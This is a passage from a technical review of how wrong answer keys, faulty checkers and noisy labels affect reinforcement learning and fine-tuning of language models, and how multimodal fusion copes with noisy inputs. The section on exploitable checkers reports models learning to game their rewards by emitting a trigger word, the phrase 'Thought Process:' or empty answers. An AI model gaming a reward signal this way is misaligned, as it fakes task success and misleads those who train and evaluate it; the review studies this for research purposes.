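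Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software hadn't recognized the same answer in a different format. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with these lists using software and a second model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They found no right keys in a final sample of 100.

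The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after GRPO training on the cleaned-up wrong keys than after training on correct keys. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, so it probably learned mostly the expected answer format from the wrong keys.

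The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at η = 0.1 to 9.8 points at η = 1. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise, though "destructive" is a strong word for the loss at the lower end of that range.

The wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. Repeating its own mistakes was easier than solving the problems, so during training it earned 149% more reward on average with wrong keys than with correct ones. Its answers also became less varied and 5% to 24% shorter. On AIME, they shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before reinforcement learning, so the training had narrowed its abilities.

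Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys. These did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. Such keys should do almost no harm if the model never produces them, so some probably matched its answers by luck. If 1 answer in a group of 16 gets a reward, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare lucky match pushes the model very strongly in an arbitrary direction.

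They then tested five modified algorithms at η = 0.5. These correct for biased updates, skip groups in which all answers get the same reward, or limit the updates differently. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none beat ordinary GRPO with the same noise by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks. One, which adjusts rewards for a known error rate, was even given the true noise fraction. That adjustment assumes that errors don't depend on the problem, but they do when the wrong key is the model's most common mistake.

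Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 are less reliable than its scores on newer problems, because it had probably seen many of those in MATH-500 during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. The 2025 AIME and 2024 AMC problems appeared after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was finished, so prior exposure can't explain the losses there.

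Human mistakes did similar harm. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and people wrote its reference queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its tasks by hand and corrected 372, so η was 0.62. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected tasks. Training on the original tasks gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test set. These models are much larger than the mathematics model, so size didn't prevent the harm. Database questions are often ambiguous, and the annotators may have misread them in the same ways as the models do.

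### Verdicts that are wrong at random

The damage is smaller when the checker makes random mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple programming problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of answers at once, with probability η. This turns every reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. The expected advantage is then

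$$(1-\eta)A_i + \eta(-A_i) = (1-2\eta)A_i,$$

with the same factor $1-2\eta$ as in the classical formula for flipped labels. Below η = 0.5, the average push is weaker but still goes in the right direction.

The clean model passed an average of 89.0% of the unit tests on 90 held-out problems. Models trained with noise scored within 1 point of this up to η = 0.2, 1.4 points lower at 0.25, and 2.0 points lower at 0.3. Scores dropped sharply at 0.4 and above. With only three to six runs per setting, the differences up to η = 0.3 are smaller than the uncertainty. At η = 0.2, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

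Reversing verdicts one answer at a time did more harm than reversing a whole group's verdicts together. At η = 0.1, the best score during training fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, or to 85.4% when the errors affected single unit tests. Part of the difference probably comes from groups in which all eight answers are right. If all eight verdicts are reversed, the rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one is reversed, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6 although it is as good as the others.

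*Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends this reasoning to checkers that are more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other. It uses the quantity

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. As long as $J$ is above zero, the theory predicts that the model still learns to answer correctly. When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, $J = 1-2\eta$. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

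In practice, $J$ is only a rough guide. Among the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. At $J = 0.3$, a code-writing model scored 16.0 when the checker erred mostly by rejecting right answers and 14.6 when it erred mostly by accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 after clean training.

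Gupta and Joshi conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic studies measured the effects of different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong verdict in one pass through the data was usually followed by a right one in the next. A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict in every pass, so repetition doesn't average it out. The noise fractions aren't directly comparable either, because a reversed verdict accepts every wrong answer in a group, while a wrong key accepts only one of them.

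### Correcting the key during training

Yang and colleagues try to correct wrong answer keys during training. As a model improves on problems with correct keys, it also improves on similar problems with wrong ones, and their method, Online Label Refinement, relies on this. In their runs with half the keys wrong, accuracy on the two groups of problems rose at about the same rate early in training and diverged only later. The model was therefore finding many of the right answers that the keys lacked early on.

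The method records the model's most common answer to each problem and the share of attempts that gave it. After five passes through the data, it replaces the answer key's entry with the model's current most common answer if that share has been rising and the same answer was also the most common one most often in earlier passes.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no prior post-training, on 800 mathematics problems. The table shows its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before reinforcement learning.

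| Noise fraction η | Inactive keys, GRPO | Inactive keys, with repair | Active keys, GRPO | Active keys, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The method raised scores by an average of 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. When half the keys were wrong (η = 0.5), the repaired run with inactive keys scored as well as the runs with 10% errors. The repaired run with active keys scored 2.1 points below the repaired run at 10%. With 4,000 problems and half the keys wrong, the method added 5.6 points for inactive keys and 3.6 for active ones.

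With active keys, however, the gain was 5.8 points at η = 0.1, 1.7 at 0.3 and 6.4 at 0.5, which suggests that runs can differ by several points by chance. The comparison also has no run with entirely correct keys, so it is unclear how much of the total loss the method recovers. At η = 0.9 with active keys, even the repaired run ended only 0.3 points above the untrained model.

These gains don't contradict Zhu and Kang, because the algorithms they tested kept the wrong keys and changed how the model learned from them, while Yang and colleagues replace the keys, which amounts to cleaning the data. Standard techniques from image classification also did badly in their tests. One of these trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are correct. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means only that all the answers in a group got the same reward. With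 half the keys wrong and active, this technique cut the average score from 35.5 to 18.1.

Replacing the answer key with the model's most common answer fails when that answer is wrong, because the mistake becomes the new key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Also requiring the answer's share to be rising helps, and when Yang and colleagues required both conditions, nearly all replacements were right. But they measured this on problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could already find many of the answers. For harder problems, checking the keys independently seems safer.

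### Mistakes that a model can exploit

A checker's mistakes are most damaging when the model can learn to trigger them. Suppose a checker rewards any answer that contains a certain phrase, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training then makes the phrase more common, and a growing share of the rewards goes to wrong answers. The checker's overall error rate may be tiny before training, because the model rarely uses the phrase at that point.

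Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted every answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Similar failures occur with real checkers. One language model used as a judge tended to accept text that opened as if reasoning would follow, and by the end 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

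A noise fraction measured before training is therefore of little use for judging a checker of this kind. Rule-based checkers are usually safer because they mostly err by rejecting right answers, which can lower a model's performance but doesn't reward bad answers. In one audit, 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Fixing such mistakes raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

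### Wrong examples in supervised fine-tuning

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter classifier that sorts messages, for example by which department should handle them. A language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training examples, and Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with wrong ones.

With all labels intact, accuracy was 86.9%. Random wrong labels lowered it by 0.2 points at a noise fraction (η) of 0.1, which could be due to chance, by 3.4 points at 0.2, and by 8.7 points at 0.4. When each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the right one, a noise fraction of 0.2 lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random labels did. The confusable options were chosen with the help of the test examples, which may exaggerate the difference, and each noisy setting was run only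 once.

Judging by their runs on smaller clean datasets, the 2,818 examples were about as useful as 1,150 clean ones when 20% had random errors, and about as useful as 550 when 20% had confusable errors. Removing the wrong examples would have left the score almost as high as with fully clean data, since three quarters of the clean data gave 87.0%. Real labelling mistakes probably fall between the two cases. When a second language model labelled the test examples, it disagreed with the first on 3.5% of them, and in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions it chose the confusable option. At that 3.5% rate, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 to 1.3 points.

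*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the type of task also matters. For three models, it compares the effects of wrong answers with those of spelling and grammar mistakes in the questions. These are the results for Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The scores measure accuracy for judging whether a review is positive, and overlap with the correct text for question answering and translation.

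| Task | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% of questions with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Question answering | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Translation | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |

Typos had hardly any effect, but wrong answers hurt performance, most of all on review ratings at η = 0.4, where the model did little better than guessing. Flipped ratings were all consistent with one another, whereas each wrong translation was an unrelated sentence, which the model mostly ignored. Individual results varied considerably. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored higher on reviews with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and it did much worse on question answering at 30% noise than at 40%.

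Those models are small or old. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in programming, finance, health and law. They used 6,000 examples each time, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. A language model then graded the answers to 100 new questions in each field. The table shows the percentage of answers the grader rated poor or dangerous when the wrong examples were obviously wrong.

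| Share of wrong examples | Programming | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper's abstract reports that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance, but its results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant. The numbers for poor and dangerous answers support the results section. The model probably knew most of the right answers already, and bad advice dominated its answers only when most of the training examples contained it.

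The evidence for the abstract's claim is the share of excellent answers. On the finance questions, this was 89% for the untuned model and 16%, 14% and 17% for models tuned on data that was 10%, 25% and 50% wrong. On law, it was 78% before tuning and 5% to 9% at those three levels. If the wrong examples were responsible, more of them should have made the results worse, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the drop, perhaps by teaching a plainer style.

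The experiment can't settle this because it includes no model fine-tuned only on correct examples. The point that Ouyang and colleagues plot as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Their tables also contain errors, including a set of finance figures repeated where the health figures should be.

At high noise fractions, subtly wrong examples harmed accuracy less than obviously wrong ones. With 75% of the examples wrong, 10% of legal answers were poor or dangerous when the errors were subtle, compared with 41% when they were obvious. However, subtle errors made the model more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training. Models tuned on financial advice that was 90% wrong gave harmful answers to 39% of such questions when the errors were subtle and 23% when they were obvious. When 50% or less of the examples were wrong, the rate was zero for both.

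Mixing in good examples doesn't always weaken the effect of bad ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that bad fine-tuning data with little effect on its own can take effect once clean, contrasting data is added.

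## How combining modalities can offset noise

Multimodal fusion gives a model a different kind of evidence about the same example, whereas adding clean examples gives it more data of the same kind. Fog that blurs a camera image hardly affects a microphone, so a model with both inputs can sometimes use the sound to recover information missing from the image. This works only if the inputs tend to fail in different ways and the model relies less on whichever is worse.

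### Early fusion, late fusion and cross-attention

Suppose a robot has to tell which room it is in using a color photo and a depth image, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

*Early fusion* combines the raw measurements. The software stacks the three color values and the depth value of each pixel, and a single network uses them to estimate the probability that the room is a kitchen, a bedroom and so on. The network can use fine details, such as a change of color exactly where the depth jumps, but the color and depth images have to line up. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists strict time alignment and sensitivity to small calibration errors among the drawbacks. If a camera turns by a thousandth of a radian, everything it records 100 meters away shifts by 10 centimeters.

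*Late fusion* combines finished predictions. Each modality has its own network, and the system takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

If the photo network gives "kitchen" 70% and "dining room" 30%, and the depth network gives them 40% and 60%, equal weights put "kitchen" ahead with 55%. If the photo's weight is only 0.2, "kitchen" drops to 46% and "dining room" leads. Late fusion, which combines separate estimates like these, can easily continue when a sensor fails. But *Physical AI* (2026) notes that separate estimates discard some of the detail in the measurements, which makes fine correspondences between modalities harder to exploit.

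*Intermediate fusion* combines features, the lists of numbers that a separate encoder network computes from each modality. The simplest way is concatenation. In the version that *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy* (2026) describes, the network joins the image features $x_v$ and text features $x_t$ end to end and multiplies them by a learned matrix:

$$h = W[x_v; x_t] + b$$

A classifier then turns $h$ into an answer. After training, $W$ is the same for every input, so a feature gets the same weight in $h$ whether it is noisy or clean.

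*Cross-attention* uses one modality to select from the other. It works like attention within a text, except that the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. For a photo with a caption, each word has a query, and each patch of the photo has a key and a value. For word $i$, the network computes

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of patch $j$, a list of numbers computed from the patch's features, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to that patch. For the word "dog", most of the weight goes to patches whose keys match its query. The output for each word is a weighted average of the patch values, and many networks then add it to the word's own features. The weights depend on the input but always add up to 1, so if every patch is noise, the output is still a mix of noise.

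Some designs therefore add a gate, a small network that sets how much each modality counts for each input. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) uses one to combine camera images with sonar. According to the paper, the gate's weights are not calibrated probabilities that a sensor is reliable.

How a model trains can matter as much as where it fuses the modalities. In one set of tests in *DIPOLE* (2025), a robot had to close a box using color images and 3D point clouds. Early fusion failed almost completely at two of the three levels of scene variation, and concatenation did better than one sensor alone but worse than the other. Cross-attention by itself only matched the better sensor. The only method that beat both sensors was cross-attention trained with modality dropout, which hides one modality at random during training.

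### Two sensors

Two rangefinders measure the same distance. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 4, which means typical errors of 1 cm and 2 cm. A system that gives the better sensor a weight of $w$ and the other $1-w$ has an error variance of

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, here zero. The variance is lowest when

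$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} = \frac{4}{1+4} = 0.8.$$

With weights of 0.8 on the better sensor and 0.2 on the worse one, the variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, a fifth less than the better sensor has alone. With equal weights it is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is higher than using the better sensor alone. Equal weights help only if the worse sensor's variance is less than three times the better one's. The weights don't have to be exact, because in this example any weight between 0 and 0.4 on the worse sensor gives a lower variance than the better sensor alone.

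But the weights have to change when a sensor's noise level changes. Suppose dust raises the better sensor's variance from 1 to 16. The old weights of 0.8 and 0.2 now give a variance of 10.4, which is worse than using the other sensor alone, with its variance of 4. Swapping the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the variance to 3.2. The review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) warns that many fusion methods assume fixed trust in each modality, which can make their predictions overconfident.

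Combining sensors reduces noise much less when their errors are correlated. If two sensors each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best combination has a variance of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, only 5% lower. A hundred such sensors would only reduce it to 0.901. Correlation can also make a poor sensor useless: with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the worse sensor is zero.

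Fusion does not reduce a bias that both sensors share. If each reads 2 cm too long, every weighted average is also 2 cm too long. The expected squared error is then 2² + 0.8 = 4.8, compared with 5 for the better sensor alone. If only the worse sensor has the bias, its weight of 0.2 reduces the bias in the average to 0.4 cm.

All this requires knowing the variances. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) tested a method that combines vehicle detections from several sources according to their uncertainty, using a Kalman filter, which repeats the two-sensor calculation as new measurements arrive. The method had lower errors in position, size and orientation than existing late-fusion methods at every noise setting. Some of those methods used fixed distance limits to decide whether two detections were the same car, and they often rejected correct matches at high noise.

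### When more modalities provably help

A neural network doesn't know its error variances and has to learn how to combine its inputs from examples. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, worked out when a model trained on all the modalities should beat one trained on only some of them. Their model has two parts, an encoder that turns the inputs into an internal representation and a predictor that turns the representation into an answer. They judge a learned representation by the extra loss that would remain with the best possible predictor on top of it. Call this the representation gap $G$, which is zero for a perfect representation. If $r$ is the expected loss on new data and $n$ the number of training examples, their first theorem says that, with high probability,

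$$r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{some}} \;\le\; G_{\text{all}} - G_{\text{some}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

With enough data, the model with the better representation therefore wins. Their second theorem limits $G$ by the training loss plus a penalty for how flexible the model is, and the penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An extra modality can't raise the lowest achievable training loss, because the model could always ignore it, but it does make the model more flexible. Leaving out constants, adding the modality pays if

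$$\hat L_{\text{some}} - \hat L_{\text{all}} \;>\; \frac{c_{\text{all}} - c_{\text{some}}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $c$ measures flexibility. If a depth sensor lowers the training loss by 0.05 and raises $c$ by 3, for example, it pays with more than 3,600 examples.

These theorems only give upper limits on the loss, so they don't guarantee that fusion will reduce the loss in a particular case. They also assume that new data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover a sensor that gets dirty after training. Under this assumption, if 20% of the training labels are wrong, 20% of the labels in the new data are wrong too.

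Huang and colleagues also assume that training finds the best fit, which real training often doesn't do. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves that a jointly trained network can learn fewer features from each modality than separate networks would, so averaging the separate networks can work better. In *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025) report results on clips of actors expressing emotions, with no added noise. Video alone gave 62.2% accuracy and sound alone 57.3%, but concatenating the two gave only 58.8%.

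*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) studies modalities that present information differently but are connected, so that a model can learn to predict one from the other. A single modality may do as well as both when there is enough data, but when data is limited, having both can improve the guaranteed error by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A second modality can therefore partly make up for missing examples.

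### Weights that follow reliability

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, studied late fusion for yes/no questions, with weights that can change from one input to the next. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the weighted average of their losses. Averaged over the data, the contribution of modality $k$, with weight $w_k$ and loss $\ell_k$, is

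$$\mathbb{E}[w_k\ell_k] = \mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_k] + \text{Cov}(w_k,\ell_k).$$

Zhang and colleagues arrive at a limit on the error that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error} \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\hat E_k + \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]R_k + \sum_k \text{Cov}(w_k,\ell_k) + K\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\hat E_k$ is the training loss of modality $k$, $R_k$ is a penalty for the flexibility of its network, and $K$ is the number of modalities. With fixed weights the covariance is zero. If the weights have the same averages but are lower whenever a modality's loss is higher, the covariance is negative and the limit is lower.

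Suppose the photo has a loss of 0.2 and the depth image a loss of 1.0 on half of the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. Fixed equal weights give an average loss of 0.6. Giving the modality with the lower loss a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 reduces the average to 0.36, because the covariances between each modality's weight and its loss add up to −0.24. Reversing these weights raises the average to 0.84.

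A fixed-weight average of two losses can't be lower than the smaller one, so the loss terms in this upper limit can't show that fixed-weight fusion beats the best single modality. The covariance term can show an advantage for fusion over the best single modality, but only if the weights track the losses, and even then the theorem compares only upper limits.

To get such weights, Zhang and colleagues built QMF (quality-aware multimodal fusion). It treats a modality as uncertain, and gives it less weight, when its classifier gives all the possible answers similar scores. During training, it also records each example's average loss in each modality and penalizes weights that don't decrease as this loss rises. On food photos with descriptions, weights and losses correlated with a strength of 0.50 on clean data and 0.74 under strong noise. Without the training penalty, the strengths were 0.27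 and 0.51. On two sets of indoor photos with depth images, they report only a mild correlation.

### Noise only in the test inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on clean data, then corrupted half of the modalities in the test data, using Gaussian noise for images and blanks for text. They also tested each modality alone. The table shows percent accuracy in naming rooms from photos and depth images, and in judging the sentiment of social media posts from text and images.

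| Task | Noise strength | Best single modality | Late fusion, fixed weights | QMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| Rooms | 5 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| Rooms | 10 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| Posts | 0 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Posts | 5 | 69.5 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Posts | 10 | 47.4 | 55.2 | 61.3 |

For rooms, the photo and the depth image are about equally informative, and fusing them with fixed weights gained roughly 6 points at every noise level. For posts, text is much more informative than the image. At a noise strength of 5, text alone scored 69.5% and the image alone 49.4%, and fixed-weight fusion scored 6 points lower than text alone. The two-sensor example predicts this loss when the worse sensor gets too much weight. At a strength of 10, text and image were about equally bad, and fusion helped again.

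QMF beat the best single modality in all six comparisons. On the room data, its score still fell 14.5 points between clean data and the strongest noise, compared with 17.8 for the photo alone, so fusion offset only a small part of the loss.

The best fusion method on clean inputs isn't always the best on noisy ones. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied simulated cars that detect other vehicles with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and share what they find. They compared their own method, SiMO, with an adapted version of BEVFusion. Both methods turn each sensor's data into a map of features seen from above. BEVFusion concatenates the maps and applies a convolution, which combines each point with its neighbors. SiMO uses attention within and between the maps and then adds the results.

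Wen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the LiDAR coordinates in the test inputs only. The noise has standard deviation σ, presumably in meters. The scores are average precision out of 100, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

| LiDAR noise σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 81 | 81 | 79 | 77 | 55 |
| SiMO | 95 | 92 | 73 | 55 | 43 |

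SiMO led BEVFusion by 14 points without noise and trailed it by 22 at σ = 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that BEVFusion's convolution smooths out noise, while SiMO passes it on because it treats each sensor's features as reliable. They didn't test this explanation, for example by adding a convolution to SiMO.

The SiMO experiments also didn't test sensors individually under noise. Without noise, a LiDAR-only model with the same feature extractor scored 96.2, slightly higher than SiMO with both sensors (94.6 to 94.9). SiMO's main advantage appears when LiDAR fails completely. With cameras alone, SiMO scored 44.8 and BEVFusion scored zero.

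On recordings from real roads, LiDAR alone scored 42.7 and the camera alone scored below 1. SiMO with both sensors scored 29.3, and 18.8 after extra training to cope with missing sensors. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's single camera view, from which it is hard to judge depth. In this case, adding the nearly useless camera made the system much worse than LiDAR alone.

Learned gates may also react too weakly to noise. In *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that compares text, sound and video before fusion and rescales each one's features. On clean opinion clips, it reached an accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 82.6% for concatenation, 83.2% for cross-attention and 83.3% for an ordinary gate. When they replaced 30% of the text steps in a test set with noise, the average gate value for text fell from 0.481 to 0.417. By their formula,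 this multiplies the text features by about 0.93 instead of 0.98, a reduction of only 5%, although individual features may have changed more. Removing text lowered accuracy by 13 points, while removing sound or video lowered it by less than one. Text is therefore probably the strongest single input, but they did not compare the full model with text alone.

### Noise in the training data as well

Xu and colleagues ran the same tests with noise only in the test inputs, then with noise in both the training and test inputs. Their method, CAL, estimates how much each modality contributes by checking how far the probability of the labelled answer drops without it and how much room it has to improve. During training, CAL gives larger updates to modalities that contribute more and more strongly compresses the features of those that contribute less. The table shows accuracy at a Gaussian noise strength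 of 10 on the same two tasks as before.

| Task and method | No noise | Noise in test inputs only | Noise in training and test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, concatenation | 70.4 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Rooms, QMF | 70.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Rooms, CAL | 71.1 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Posts, concatenation | 64.1 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Posts, QMF | 78.1 | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Posts, CAL | 77.9 | 63.7 | 78.0 |

Concatenation gained only 2 to 4 points from training on noisy inputs, while QMF and CAL gained 6 to 15. On posts, CAL did as well with noise throughout as with no noise. So a model needs to be able to give less weight to bad inputs to benefit much from noisy training examples.

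However, the training inputs had the same kind and strength of noise as the test inputs, so training on them also prepared the models for the test. The researchers didn't test the noise-trained models on clean inputs, which they would have needed to do to measure the harm from flawed training data. They also didn't train any single modality on noisy data. Text alone scored 47.4% on posts when only the test inputs were noisy, but a text model trained on text with blanks might have recovered much of that loss without any image.

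Small differences in these results mean little. The test set of posts has 519 examples, so chance alone can easily move a score by 2 points. On rooms with another kind of noise, CAL's accuracy even rose from 67.4% to 69.1% as the noise got stronger.

*Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution* (Mai, Han and Hu, 2026) also puts noise in both training and test data. Its method, UMQ, estimates the quality of each modality, uses the others to repair the poor ones, and then sends each example to sub-networks that specialize in particular combinations of good and bad inputs. Mai, Han and Hu added noise to the text, sound and video of short opinion clips, at rates from 10% to 70%, and compared UMQ with two older methods. The table shows how often each method correctly judged an opinion as positive or negative, and its average error on a scale from −3 to 3.

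| Method | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, 70% noise | Average error, no noise | Average error, 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIB | 87.8 | 82.1 | 0.66 | 3.15 |
| Multimodal Boosting | 88.5 | 84.4 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| UMQ | 90.1 | 85.8 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The three methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, 4 to 6 points, and differed mostly in how much their errors on the scale grew. At 70% noise, C-MIB's average error was larger than if it had always answered zero, which can never be off by more than 3. Mai and colleagues don't compare the methods with a model that uses a single modality, so it is unclear how much of UMQ's stability comes from fusion and how much from text alone.

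When UMQ trained with Gaussian noise and was tested on two other types, its accuracy averaged 86.8% over all noise levels, compared with 87.4% when it had trained on the types used in testing. At 70% noise, the gap was 1.8 points. Both new types were also random, so the test doesn't cover errors with a pattern.

### Which flaws in training data fusion can offset

In these experiments, the researchers damaged the inputs but not the labels. The results support using fusion with reliability weights against random damage to training inputs, at least when the inputs will have similar damage in use. They don't show how much accuracy fusion recovers on clean inputs after training on flawed data. A direct test would be to train the fused model and each single modality on the same flawed data, at several noise fractions η, and score them all on clean inputs with correct labels.

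Wrong labels are harder to offset because all the modalities in an example share one label. If an annotator marks a kitchen as a bedroom, the photo network and the depth network both learn from the same error, like the 2 cm bias in both rangefinders. A second modality can still help indirectly if it makes the task learnable from fewer examples. Randomly flipping 20% of yes/no labels leaves 36% of the data's value, and the second modality can make up for part of that loss. It doesn't correct the labels, though, and it would help a model trained on clean labels in the same way.

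Wrong labels could also distort the weights given to each modality. QMF learns to give less weight to a modality with a high training loss. If a kitchen photo is wrongly labelled "bedroom", a photo network that correctly recognizes the kitchen has a high loss and may therefore get less weight. CAL has the same weakness, since it measures a modality's contribution by the probability of the labelled answer. None of the tests above checked for this problem.

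Combining modalities can help correct systematic errors when the modalities get their information independently. Depth sensor readings don't come from web text, so they can conflict with a wrong caption that thousands of pages repeat. If the image is a diagram based on the same wrong text, it will match the caption, and a method that weights inputs by confidence will rely on both. Web captions can also be paired with the wrong image.

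Fusion helps least with sampling bias. A dataset with few rural kitchens has few photos of them and few depth images. The depth images may still help if rural kitchens look different but have a familiar layout, because the model can apply what it learned about layout from other kitchens. If the layout is also unfamiliar, the model needs more examples of rural kitchens, whichever sensors record them.

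## Noisy pairs and reliance on one modality in large image-text models

In most fusion experiments, the sensors record the same scene at the same moment. Large image-text models learn from much more loosely matched pairs, made when website owners put a picture next to some text. Researchers call the text beside a photo of a bicycle a caption, whether it describes the bicycle, repeats the file name or advertises free shipping.

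### Contrastive training

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the starting point for much of this work. It has one encoder network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs. It moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other $N-1$ captions. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) gives the loss as

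$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(\langle v_i,t_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,t_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

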